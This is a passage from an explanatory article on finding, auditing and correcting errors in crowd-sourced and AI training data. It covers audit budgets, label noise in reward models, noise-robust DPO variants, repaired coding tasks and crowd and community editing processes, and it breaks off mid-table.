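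A later Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), did measure factual accuracy. It had an AI checker and crowd raters judge 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

| Who gives the verdict | Correct |
|---|---|
| One crowd rater | 75.1% |
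| Majority of the crowd raters | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker when confident, crowd majority otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same, with the AI's search results and evidence shown to the crowd | 91.3% |

The crowd took over on only 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd majority 71.3%. Seeing the AI's evidence helped individual raters when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they repeated its mistakes.

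CriticGPT's objections are closer to reasoning and verdicts than to evidence, so this is a reason to make a critic quote a source for each objection. Quoting sources may not help for long, however. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, one rater working alone was right 82.7% of the time. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence score made raters less accurate.

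### A checking budget

Suppose 1,000 of a collection's 10,000 answers contain errors, and a person needs 20 minutes to check an answer, plus extra time to rewrite it if it is false. Suppose also that 35% of the 1,000 most suspect answers are wrong, and that the person never misses an error.

| Plan | Hours | Errors found | Minutes per error found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 3,333 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
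| Check 1,000 at random | 333 | 100 | 200 | 900 |
| Check the 1,000 most suspect | 333 | 350 | 57 | 650 |

Checking the most suspect answers first finds three and a half times as many errors as checking at random for the same amount of time. But 650 of the 9,000 unchecked answers (7.2%) still contain errors. Random checking would take about 277 minutes to find each one, so if the budget grows, it is better to continue down the ranked list as long as doing so finds errors faster than random checking.

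A precision of 35% is realistic in at least one case. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong labels in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets. Each example has a statement, a document, and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. Four language models judged every example. If a model disagreed with the human label, three other AI judges assessed its reasoning, and people inspected the example only if all three approved.

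This left 344 examples, each of which took about four minutes to inspect. The original label was wrong in 117 (34%), the models were wrong in 68, and the other 159 (46%) were too ambiguous to settle. The hypothetical budget does not include such ambiguous cases.

### Random audits

Nobody inspected the other 1,405 examples in that study, so Seo and colleagues can report only a minimum number of wrong labels. The first line of the invented budget assumes that 1,000 answers are wrong, but a real checker wouldn't know the total either. After checking the suspects, the checker would know only that 350 of them were wrong, which could be true of collections with very different numbers of errors.

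| Errors in the whole collection | Errors found among the suspects | Errors missed | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 350 | 0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 350 | 650 | 35% |
| 3,500 | 350 | 3,150 | 10% |

In the last row, the ranking is useless because 1,000 answers picked at random would also contain about 350 errors. Applying the suspect answers' error rate to the whole collection gives an estimate of 3,500 errors, and assuming that the unchecked answers are correct gives 350, but both estimates can be badly wrong.

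The remedy is to check some of the unchecked answers at random. Suppose the checker draws 300 of the 9,000, spends 100 hours on them, and finds 22 errors, a rate of 7.3%. The 95% margin of error for a random sample is roughly

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the error rate in the sample and n is its size. Here it is about 3 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 660 missed errors, with a plausible range from about 400 to 925. Adding the 350 already found gives a total of about 1,010, so the check of the suspects found about 35% of all errors, or between 27% and 47% allowing for the margin.

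A sample of 100 would take only 33 hours, but the margin would grow to about 5 points, and the number missed could be from about 200 to 1,100. Even if a sample of 300 answers turns up no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 90 answers in 9,000.

If there is money for only 1,000 checks, 300 can go to the random audit and 700 to the top of the ranked list. This finds fewer errors than checking only the list, but without the audit nobody can tell whether 3% or 30% of the collection is wrong. The random sample is best drawn from the whole collection before ranking, because it can then also serve as the hand-checked sample for choosing a ranking method.

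The audit still misses errors that the checker fails to recognise. Hiding answers with known errors among the rest, as Huang and colleagues did, gives an estimate of how many. If a checker catches 80% of the planted errors, the sample probably contains about 27 or 28 errors rather than the 22 found, and the estimated number missed in the collection rises from 660 to 825. The checker shouldn't know which answers come from the suspect list, since people may look harder for errors when they expect them.

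### Weighting checks by harm

The budget counts a wrong Nobel date and a wrong drug dose as one error each. A better order of work would also consider the damage an error could do and the time needed to check it:

priority = probability of an error × harm if wrong ÷ minutes to check

Suppose the Nobel answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, a harm score of 1, and a checking time of 20 minutes. Its priority is 0.4 × 1 / 20 = 0.02. An answer about the dose of a heart drug has a 10% chance of being wrong, a harm score of 20, and a checking time of 40 minutes. Its priority is 0.1 × 20 / 40 = 0.05, so it is checked first. Ranking by the chance of being wrong alone would put the Nobel answer well ahead of it.

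The harm figure is a judgment, and it can change which answers are checked first. If the harm of a wrong dose were set at 5, that answer's priority would fall to 0.0125 and the Nobel answer would go first. Setting a few broad harm levels for whole subjects, such as medicine, law and general knowledge, is probably easier to defend than scoring each answer. The probability of error can also be misjudged, because a model's uncertainty is a poor guide when the model has learned a common medical misconception.

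Huang and colleagues had specialists check 40 claims per report, chosen for importance and risk. *Factcheck-Bench* also labels claims by importance, but bases this on how central a claim is to its answer. Its annotators put 419 of the 678 claims in the top level and only 32 in the bottom one, so using these labels to choose which claims to check would save little work. The labels also don't measure how much harm a false claim could do. A remark at the end of a recipe that a certain mushroom is safe to eat may matter more than everything before it.

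Random audits should be divided by the same subjects. If 5% of the unchecked answers are medical, a random sample of 300 will contain only about 15 of them, too few to estimate their error rate. The checker can instead draw 100 medical answers and 200 others, estimate each group's error rate, and weight each rate by the group's share of the unchecked answers. If the audit finds errors in 12% of the medical answers and 7% of the others, the estimated overall rate is 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 7% = 7.25%. Pooling the 300 answers would overstate the rate at 8.7%, because medical answers make up a third of the sample. Even a low error rate may be unacceptable for answers about doses, drug interactions or emergencies, so it makes sense to check all of those and keep sampling the rest.

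## Discarding, relabelling or editing a flagged example

When a check confirms that a flagged example is wrong, a developer can discard it, change its label or rewrite the false sentence. The developer can also leave it in place, because a large collection can absorb some errors. Researchers can measure how many most easily for label errors, which they can create in any number by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in preference pairs.

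### What wrong labels cost

Wu trained reward models on Anthropic-HH, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, after swapping the labels in a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs. Each model then scored 8,552 test pairs that kept their original labels. Wu trained a model with 86 million parameters from five random starting points and one with 2 billion parameters from three.

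The swaps reduced the reward margin much more than pairwise accuracy, so a developer who tracks only accuracy could miss most of the damage. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, while the reward margin is the average difference between the two scores, r(chosen) − r(rejected). According to a curve fitted to the results, the smaller model's margin halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped, and the larger model's halves at 32.6%. But the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and was still above 61% with 30% swapped.

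The Bradley–Terry model helps to explain the difference. If a share p of raters prefers one answer, and random swaps reverse a share q of the labels, the share of labels in favour of that answer becomes

p′ = (1 − q)p + q(1 − p)

The score difference that minimises the loss is then log(p′/(1 − p′)). The table shows this difference for an answer that 90% of raters prefer.

| Labels swapped | Labels in favour of the better answer | Best score difference |
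|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The difference in score between the better and worse answers halves when about 19% of labels are swapped, but the better answer still scores higher until swaps reach 50%. The smaller difference matters because other features of an answer can then outweigh it. In Wu's tests, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped.

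Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained without swaps. Picking helped less as the swaps increased. At 50% swaps, the picks were no better than random choices, although the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

Errors on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when the swapped pairs were those with the largest margins. Close pairs are also the hardest for raters and automatic judges to settle.

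These figures probably understate the danger of factual errors, because a misconception that most raters share reverses a preference instead of weakening it. If the same raters labelled the test set, the reversal would be scored as correct. The original Anthropic-HH labels are also very noisy, so "0% swapped" means only that Wu added no errors.

Accidental errors can spoil almost as many labels as the experiment swapped at its highest rate. Wu recalls that fixing a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug months after the dataset's release, by inspecting the data by hand.

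### Treating the Nobel answers

In the Nobel example, answer A wrongly names Dorothy Hodgkin, B correctly names Maria Goeppert Mayer, and C wrongly names Lise Meitner. The raters preferred A to both B and C. The effect of discarding, relabelling or editing a flagged example depends on where A appears.

| Example | Relabel | Discard | Edit A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | repairs the pair | removes the error and a usable comparison | leaves two true answers in an untested order |
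| A chosen over C | puts Meitner in Hodgkin's place | removes both falsehoods | puts a true answer above a false one |
| B chosen over A | creates a label error | wastes a good pair | may create a label error |
| A as a demonstration | impossible, there is no second answer | removes the falsehood | gives the model a true answer to imitate |

Relabelling is the repair that takes the least work, since it only swaps two entries, but it assumes that the rejected answer should be preferred, which isn't true for the pair of A and C. It can also affect more than the model's preferences, because some developers train on the chosen answers as demonstrations before they use the pairs. Swapping A and C would then teach the model to write that Meitner won in 1944.

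Discarding is safer because the checker only needs to know that something is wrong, not what the right answer is. But it loses the prompt and every true statement in the answer. If examples on difficult subjects are discarded more often than others, the collection also becomes less varied. Suppose 500 of 10,000 demonstrations are about little-known chemists, and a developer discards 40% of those and 10% of the rest. The chemists' share falls from 5% to 3.4%.

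How much data is lost by discarding flagged examples depends heavily on the flagging method. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program for finding label errors, on several collections. It flagged 39% of the labelled answers in Anthropic-HH but only 6% in UltraFeedback. The reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used had contradicted 20–30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback. The two UltraFeedback figures are not strictly comparable, since Cleanlab's covers single answers and the reward model's covers pairs, but a developer who discarded every flagged example would end up with a very different collection depending on the method.

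Pan and colleagues propose leaving suspect ratings out while a reward model trains. Their method compares each stored rating with the model's scores for answers of similar meaning, and uses only a fixed share of the ratings, those that fit best. The developer has to set that share without knowing how many ratings are wrong. The method could also leave out a specialist's correct rating if that rating contradicts a misconception found in many similar answers.

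Editing keeps the prompt and the true parts of the answer, but the editor has to correct every statement that depends on the mistake. If an editor only replaces Hodgkin's name with Goeppert Mayer's in answer A, the year she won (1964) and the reason (using X-rays to work out the structure of molecules) will both be wrong.

The old preference also applies only to the old text. Raters who liked the polished original would probably still like the edited A, but nobody has compared it with B, so they would need to vote again. Ranking the edited A above C for accuracy requires no new vote, because LAION's ranking rule already places a correct answer above an incorrect one. An editor can also pair the edited A with the original A. The edited version again ranks higher, and the two texts differ mainly in the statements that needed correcting.

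A false answer in the rejected place needs no treatment if the chosen answer is true. Editing it could even do harm. If A were corrected in the pair that ranks B over A, both answers would be true, but the stored label would still favour B, the shorter one, even if a user would find A more helpful. A false demonstration always needs treatment.

### Removal and flipping in PrefCleanBench

The largest comparison of discarding and relabelling is Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench. Ten of its 13 cleaning methods come from five flagging rules, such as a vote among outside reward models, each used once to remove the flagged examples and once to flip their labels. The other three only remove examples. Yeh and Li tested all 13 on four datasets: Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains prompts written to draw out harmful answers.

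They trained a separate copy of Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on each cleaned dataset and on the original. They first trained each copy to imitate the chosen answers, then trained it on the pairs with DPO, making one pass over the data each time. A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored each copy's answers. The table gives the average scores after cleaning by the votes of six other reward models. Scores are comparable only within a row.

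| Dataset | Not cleaned | Majority vote, removed | Majority vote, flipped | Unanimous vote, removed | Unanimous vote, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.28 | 6.84 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.20 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.21 | 5.37 |

When examples were flagged by majority vote, removing them worked better than flipping them on all four datasets. Flipping also left the model worse than no cleaning on three of them, and halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF. Across all five flagging rules and four datasets, removal scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons. Flipping scored higher with a unanimous vote on Anthropic-HH and HelpSteer2, and with two other rules on UltraFeedback.

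The result for Anthropic-HH makes sense if labels that contradict all six models are more likely to be plain mistakes, which flipping repairs. Yeh and Li point out that flipping doesn't fix most other problems, such as a pair with two harmful answers. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had passed. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any details about the products. The answers tended to be generic or made up, so neither deserved to be labelled the better one. Some of the flagged labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

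That last problem is serious whenever correct labels far outnumber wrong ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs with 500 wrong labels, a judge with 90% accuracy flagged 450 of the wrong labels along with 950 correct ones.

| Treatment of the 1,400 flagged pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% |
| Flip them all | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
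| Discard them all | 8,600 | 50 | 0.6% |
| Check by hand and flip only the wrong ones | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

Flipping flagged labels without checking them reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half the flags are right. Discarding the flagged examples reduces it if any flag is right, but in this case also removes about two correct labels for each wrong one.

In PrefCleanBench, removing the pairs that all six models flagged lowered the score on PKU-SafeRLHF from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing every pair that a majority flagged raised it to 8.48. This result is harder to explain, because the second set includes all the pairs in the first. Yeh and Li give no margins of error for these figures, so single results deserve some caution. The advantage of removal over flipping after a majority vote is better supported, because two further reward models gave the same result on all four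 datasets.

GPT-4o also compared answers from the cleaned and uncleaned models on 200 test prompts per dataset. It rated the cleaned model's answer at least as good in 65–77% of cases after removal by majority vote, and in 50–70% after flipping. These figures include ties, so 50% is a poor result.

Removing data did little harm to these scores in some cases. One method kept only the 6,000 or so prompts in Anthropic-HH that touched on the most subjects or tasks, and the model scored 6.72, compared with 6.00 when trained on the whole dataset. But on UltraFeedback, when Yeh and Li removed the 10, 20, 30 and 40% of pairs with the lowest reward gaps, the score fell from 4.11 to 3.99, 3.89, 3.84 and 3.73. An average score doesn't show whether the model lost knowledge of a rare subject.

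All of this evidence concerns general preference. Accuracy was only one of seven qualities in GPT-4o's instructions, and the benchmark doesn't test factual accuracy. Reward models were used both to select the pairs to remove and to score the outcome, so any bias they share would make the cleaning look better than it was. A comparison with human judgments supported GPT-4o's verdicts, but it covered only 50 prompts from Anthropic-HH. Yeh and Li had no verified labels, so they could not count how many wrong labels each method found or how many correct ones it flagged. They also didn't test editing.

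### Correcting labels during training

A developer doesn't have to choose between trusting a label and reversing it. Some variants of DPO estimate how reliable each label is while the model trains, and adjust its influence. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every pair a weight w between 0 and 1. If p is the probability, according to the model in training, that a rater would prefer the stored chosen answer, the probability of seeing the stored label is

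P(label) = w·p + (1 − w)(1 − p)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With w = 1 it is the ordinary DPO loss, and with w = 0 it is the same as if the pair's preference label were flipped. With w = ½ the probability is always ½, so the model learns nothing from the pair, just as if it had been discarded.

Suppose the stored label marks A as better than B, but the model gives that label a probability of only 0.1. The last column gives the push towards A, which is how fast the loss falls as A's lead over B grows.

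| Weight w | Treatment | P(label) | Push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trust the label | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | trust it partly | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | ignore the pair | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | reverse the label | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Most of the benefit comes from ignoring the wrong label. Reversing it adds only a small push towards B, because the model already favours B. A weight of 0.75 removes five-sixths of the harm while leaving some allowance in case the label was right.

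Luo and colleagues begin with ordinary DPO and then alternate between updating the weight on each preference pair and updating the model. A pair keeps its full weight if the model's ranking matches the label or contradicts it only mildly. Beyond that, the weight falls as the contradiction grows.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) mixes three losses for each pair: one that uses the label as given, one that reverses it, and one that treats the pair as a tie and discourages a strong preference either way. The proportions depend on how far the current model's preference departs from its recent average. Early in training, when these preferences mean little, the method uses ordinary DPO.

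They argue that discarding wastes information because a reversed label still shows which answer is better, once someone recognises the reversal. In a test on four sets of prompts, a reward model scored answers from a model trained with the full method above those from one trained with ordinary DPO 59.0% of the time. The figure was 51.6% without the reversing loss and 53.4% for a version that only reduced the influence of doubtful pairs. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, the full method averaged 60.5% and the next best alternative 55.5%.

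Luo and colleagues compared both methods on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three training runs per setting. They flipped some labels at random and recorded which ones, so they could check whether each method's corrections fell on the flipped labels. The win rates are against ordinary DPO trained on labels without added flips, as judged by a reward model.

| Labels flipped | DPO win rate | PLC-DPO win rate | RW-DPO win rate | PLC-DPO correction on flipped pairs | RW-DPO correction on flipped pairs |
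|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | n/a | n/a |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 51% |

RW-DPO is Luo and colleagues' own method. Both RW-DPO and PLC-DPO cope with flipped labels much better than ordinary DPO. But flipped pairs received a share of PLC-DPO's correction equal to their share of the data, as they would if the correction were random. PLC-DPO's advantage in this test therefore can't come from recognising the flipped labels. Softer training on every pair may be enough to produce it, since both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped.

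Cho and colleagues report a better result from their own check. With 20% of labels corrupted, the method's weights separated corrupted pairs from the others with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. They still warn against treating the weights as an audit of the dataset.

RW-DPO identified errors more accurately but still missed most of them. It reduced the weight of 30–31% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the others, and at most half of its flags were right. With the settings for this test, no flagged pair's weight fell below one half, so the method never reversed a label. Its success is evidence that partly discarding doubtful pairs helps, but it doesn't show whether flipping them would.

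Better detection methods may not help much when each pair has only one vote. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on detection when half the labels are flipped and the detector knows the true strength of every preference. If 88% of reliable raters would choose B over A, the detector still misjudges 12% of the labels, because a vote for A could come from a flip or from one of the 12% who prefer A. If only 62% would choose B, it misjudges 38%.

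Like any check that relies on a model's own knowledge, both methods also let a wrong label keep its influence if the model has learned the same falsehood. The pair of A and C is best treated as a tie, although this doesn't make the answers true or protect a model that has already learned A as a demonstration. Neither paper's win rates measure factual accuracy.

### Repaired coding tasks

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared original training data with carefully audited data. The data came from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks. Each task describes a software fault, and the model earns a reward if its fix passes hidden tests. These tests serve the same purpose as crowd-sourced labels, and they can also be wrong. For example, a test might require an exact warning message that the description never mentions, and so reject a good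 fix.

Two language models inspected the tests, but a suspected error counted only if a reasonable alternative fix failed the test when run. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected correct fixes. The researchers tried to repair such tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description, then repeated the audit. Only 184 of 588 attempts passed. The number of successful fixes in eight tries rose by an average of 2.1 on the repaired tasks but did not rise on unchanged tasks.

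They then trained a model with 9 billion parameters on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded on two collections of new tasks.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with those the model never solved replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
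| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

The audited set beat the original by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points on the two collections, although the sets were the same size and about equally difficult. The results of individual runs overlapped on each collection, but when averaged over both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. Replacing the tasks that the model never solved brought no comparable gain, even though 74% of them had faulty tests, against 20% of the tasks that it sometimes solved.

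The filter failed because the model learns from differences between the rewards for its eight tries at each task, so a task on which every try fails teaches it almost nothing. The faulty tests that affected training belonged to tasks that the model sometimes solved, and the filter kept those. With demonstrations, by contrast, an answer to which the model assigns a low probability has a large effect on it. Discarding the least probable demonstrations could therefore remove errors that affect training, but also correct answers on unfamiliar subjects.

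The study by Zhang and colleagues provides little evidence on whether repairing an example is better than discarding it. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired description, so the gain comes mainly from replacing faulty tasks with sound ones. The repairs also changed the prompt rather than the answer. The equivalent for a crowd-sourced question would be to change "Who was the second woman to win the prize?" to "Who was the second woman to win the Nobel Prize in Physics?", so that raters can tell which answer is right.

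Factual answers are also harder to audit than code. A program passes or fails a test, but someone checking a claim may find no evidence, or a page about the wrong person. For the same effort, an audit of crowd-written answers would probably remove fewer errors than an audit of code, and some of its corrections would be wrong.

The replacement method is easier to apply here. Zhang and colleagues drew the audited tasks from the same ranges of difficulty as the original ones, so the cleaned set did not become easier. Similarly, a developer who discards a false answer about a little-known chemist could replace it with a checked answer on the same subject, so that the collection keeps its hardest topics.

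## How corrections are proposed, made and reviewed

Once a check shows that an answer is false, someone has to correct it. The correction can contain errors too, since an editor may replace one wrong name with another, or fix a date but miss a sentence that depends on it. An edit also changes text that other people have already rated, ranked and replied to. Anyone editing crowd-sourced answers therefore needs a way to check the edits and a record of what each one replaced.

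### An experiment in rewriting

In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 40 people a total of 150 Chinese answers to correct. Language models had written the answers, so the experiment is evidence about how crowds edit answers, not how they write them. The answers came from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in 14 languages, whose makers wrote questions from Wikipedia pages and selected answers that read well but appeared to contain false statements.

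Each participant received 15 answers. Half of the participants could look up facts on Google, and the other half could ask GPT-4o, which listed its web sources. Two people using Google and two using GPT-4o corrected each answer, which produced 600 rewrites. Participants were instructed to make the answer accurate, keep its structure and style where possible, and draw on several sources without copying from them. A word processor recorded every deletion and insertion.

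One question asked for the first film that David Sandberg directed. The table shows how one participant corrected the answer, in translation.

| Original answer | Correction |
|---|---|
| The year 1993 | changed to 2016 |
| *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* | changed to *Lights Out* |
| A second sentence, on the film's Palme d'Or and its importance for independent cinema | deleted |

The participant had to delete the second sentence because it began with "This film", which would have meant *Lights Out* after the first two changes. But the sentence was true of *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, which did win the Palme d'Or. Liu and colleagues count every deleted token as part of an error, so their count can include true statements. A reviewer might also ask which David Sandberg the question means, because another Swedish director of that name made the short film *Kung Fury*.

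In a small pilot study, people spent 3–5 minutes on each answer. In the main experiment, participants took an average of 61 minutes to correct 15 answers, or about 4 minutes each, and earned 40 yuan (about $5.50). Annotators for *Factcheck-Bench* took 15–30 minutes per answer, but they also recorded evidence for each claim. On average, participants in the main experiment deleted about 237 tokens per answer and inserted about 109, so the corrected answers were much shorter than the originals. Anyone comparing models trained on the two versions would have to account for this difference in length.

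Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the tools in the time people took or in the amount of text they deleted or inserted. People with Google took 61.8 minutes and people with GPT-4o took 61.1. With 20 people per tool, however, the margin of error on the difference in time is about 9 minutes, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate advantage for one tool.

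Participants from outside computer science deleted about 25% more text than those with a computing background. Liu and colleagues suggest that most of the non-computing participants had studied the humanities and so knew more about the history and art in the questions. This was one of several comparisons and could be due to chance, but it fits the common-sense view that editors should know the subject.

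### Agreement between the rewriters

Four people corrected each answer, which makes six pairs of people who either did or didn't treat a given token in the same way. If k out of n people delete the token, the share of pairs in agreement is

agreement = 1 − k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)/2)

With four people, agreement on a token is 100% if all or none of them delete it, 50% if one or three do, and 33% if two do. The average in the experiment was 79.61%. The measure does not correct for chance agreement, which would be 50% if each person deleted half the tokens at random.

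The original Mu-SHROOM annotators marked the false passages without rewriting them. Liu and colleagues compared marking with rewriting by the average number of tokens per answer that enough people had marked or deleted.

| Agreement required | Marking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of annotators | 195 tokens | 269 tokens |
| 75% of annotators | 87 tokens | 226 tokens |
| All annotators | 30 tokens | 157 tokens |

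They conclude that rewriting keeps people more focused and leads them to find more errors. Part of the gap has other causes. Up to six people marked each answer, but only four rewrote it, and unanimity is harder to reach in a larger group. If each person had an 80% chance of spotting a false token, four people would all spot it 41% of the time and six people only 26%. The rewriters also had better search tools than the markers, who used Wikipedia. Rewriters may delete true words to make a sentence read properly, so more deleted tokens do not always mean more errors found.

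The agreement score was also higher for rewriting (75.6%) than for marking (46.2%). (Liu and colleagues do not explain why the 75.6% differs from 79.61%.) The 46.2% is surprisingly low, since people who all marked text at random at the same rate would average at least 50%. This could be because some annotators mark only the noun at fault, while others mark the phrase or the whole sentence. Rewriting probably reduces this problem because the editor has to produce a proper sentence, which settles where the deletion should begin and end.

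These figures don't measure whether the new answers were true. Agreement covers only the deletions, so two people who delete "1993" and insert different years count as agreeing. Liu and colleagues report no fact-check of the 600 rewrites, which could easily contain new mistakes, with 109 tokens inserted per answer. Comparing the rewrites could help with such a check. If someone using Google and someone using GPT-4o insert the same year, they are less likely to have copied the same mistake than two people using the same tool. Where the insertions differ, a third person can look up the fact.

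Relying on one editor per answer would also be risky. In a list of films by Andrei Konchalovsky, one of the four rewriters left in *Russian Ark*, which another director made.

### Corrections by a community

Volunteers can also correct a public collection after its release. Alpaca is a collection of 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model wrote. According to Weber-Genzel and colleagues, members of the open-source community corrected errors in it partly by hand and partly with rules, in a separate project called AlpacaDataCleaned.

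Rules are good for fixing errors with a recognisable form. A rule can find every empty answer or leftover "NoInput" stub in a few seconds, and it can flag prompts that contain a web address, such as a request to summarise a *New York Times* article that the model could not open. A simple program could also have caught the answer that gave the average of five numbers as 6.4 instead of 6.8. But a false statement about history has no recognisable form, so a person or a fact-checking program has to look it up. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' Alpaca sample, noise was far more common than errors of fact or mathematics. Cleaning by rule could therefore make a collection look much tidier but leave most of its factual errors in place.

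The sample cannot be used to measure how many of the community's corrections were right, because the researchers paired each original example with the most similarly worded one in the cleaned version, which was not necessarily its corrected form. If each example had kept its ID number during cleaning, anyone could have compared its two versions directly.

Super-Natural Instructions had a more formal process. It contains 1,616 tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, each with instructions and many examples. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, describe how 88 contributors submitted the tasks through GitHub, a website for sharing and reviewing code. Each submission was a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect and comment on before it becomes part of the project. It then went through three stages:

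1. An automatic test looked for missing fields, duplicate examples and very uneven labels.
2. One or two other expert contributors reviewed the submission and sent it back until they were satisfied, which took 4–6 rounds over several days on average.
3. Crowd workers commented on typos and unclear instructions in the English tasks, and one of the researchers used the comments to revise the instructions.

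The third stage left out the 576 tasks in other languages, because the researchers had trouble finding good crowd workers for them.

Most of this careful work went into the instructions. Reviewers had to confirm that an average speaker of the language could do the task from its instructions. Each task has 3,106 examples on average, far too many for one or two people to fact-check.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used GitHub's version history to see what review had changed in 1,613 tasks. At least one answer differed between the first uploaded version and the latest one in 455 of them (28%). All three experts agreed for only 17 of these 455 tasks that at least 90% of the changed examples had contained an error. This was a strict test, and many of the other changes may have been worthwhile, for instance if they fixed a few wrong answers in a long list. Still, the comparison is not evidence that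 peer review removed many false statements.

It was better suited to mistakes that run through a whole task. One pair of sentences about two different stock indexes had the label "Yes", which was supposed to mean that they were paraphrases. If a contributor has swapped "Yes" and "No" throughout a task, a reviewer can spot the problem in a few examples and correct thousands of answers at once.

### Editing in OpenAssistant

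None of the five steps in OpenAssistant's collection process was for correcting replies. A volunteer who noticed a false reply could rate it badly, or write a better reply to the same message, which others might then rank higher. LAION's *Open-Assistant Discussions* include a proposal titled "Option to correct the assistant response", labelled "needs discussion".

Late in the project, moderators gained a way to edit messages. LAION's *Releases*, the release notes for the software, list "Moderator Message Editing" and an "Edit history viewer" among the changes in version 0.0.3-alpha30. The same version let moderators page through flagged messages, and an earlier one sent a notification to the project's chat server when someone flagged a message. By this stage, a moderator could learn of a suspect message, correct it and look up its earlier versions. The one-line entries don't cover how the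 software stored those versions or whether an edited reply kept its old ratings and rankings.

According to LAION's documentation, each ranking example consists of the conversation so far and the competing replies in order of preference. Each message contains only its text and its writer's role, with no version number. If a moderator corrected a false reply and the project exported the rankings again, the corrected text could take the rank that volunteers had given the false one, and a developer who downloaded the file would have no way to tell.

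OpenAssistant shut down before it had developed a full editing process. In *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the programmer Simon Willison summarises a video of 24 October 2023 in which the founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced the closure. Other teams had used the dataset to train their models, which the project counted as a success, but it could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. LAION's documentation now opens with a notice that the project has concluded.

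The announcement is weak evidence of what editing alone costs because it combines the costs of moderation and servers. It does show that a project should not count on having moderators for as long as people use its data. After the moderators have left, developers can still correct a collection by publishing a separate file that lists each faulty message with its old and new text. Anyone with a copy of the collection can then apply the changes.

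Volunteers can also correct a false reply by adding a true one beside it instead of editing it. This works well in a branching collection like OpenAssistant. The old ratings remain valid because the old text stays the same, and the two replies form a useful preference pair once someone ranks the true one higher. The false reply still has to be kept out of the demonstrations.

### Edits drafted by a model

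A language model can draft corrections much faster than a person. It needs more than a request to improve the answer, because improving the style of a false answer only makes the error harder to notice. A safer procedure separates checking from writing. The model first searches for evidence on each claim, as in any fact-check, and then takes three more steps:

1. Identify the exact words that the evidence contradicts.
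2. Draft the smallest change that makes the answer true.
3. Check every claim in the new answer, including the ones that the model did not mean to change.

Small changes preserve the writer's style and are easier to review, but the smallest possible change is often wrong. In the Nobel example, answer A wrongly names Dorothy Hodgkin as the second woman to win the physics prize, in 1964, for her work with X-rays. The table compares five ways to edit the answer.

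| Change to answer A | Result |
|---|---|
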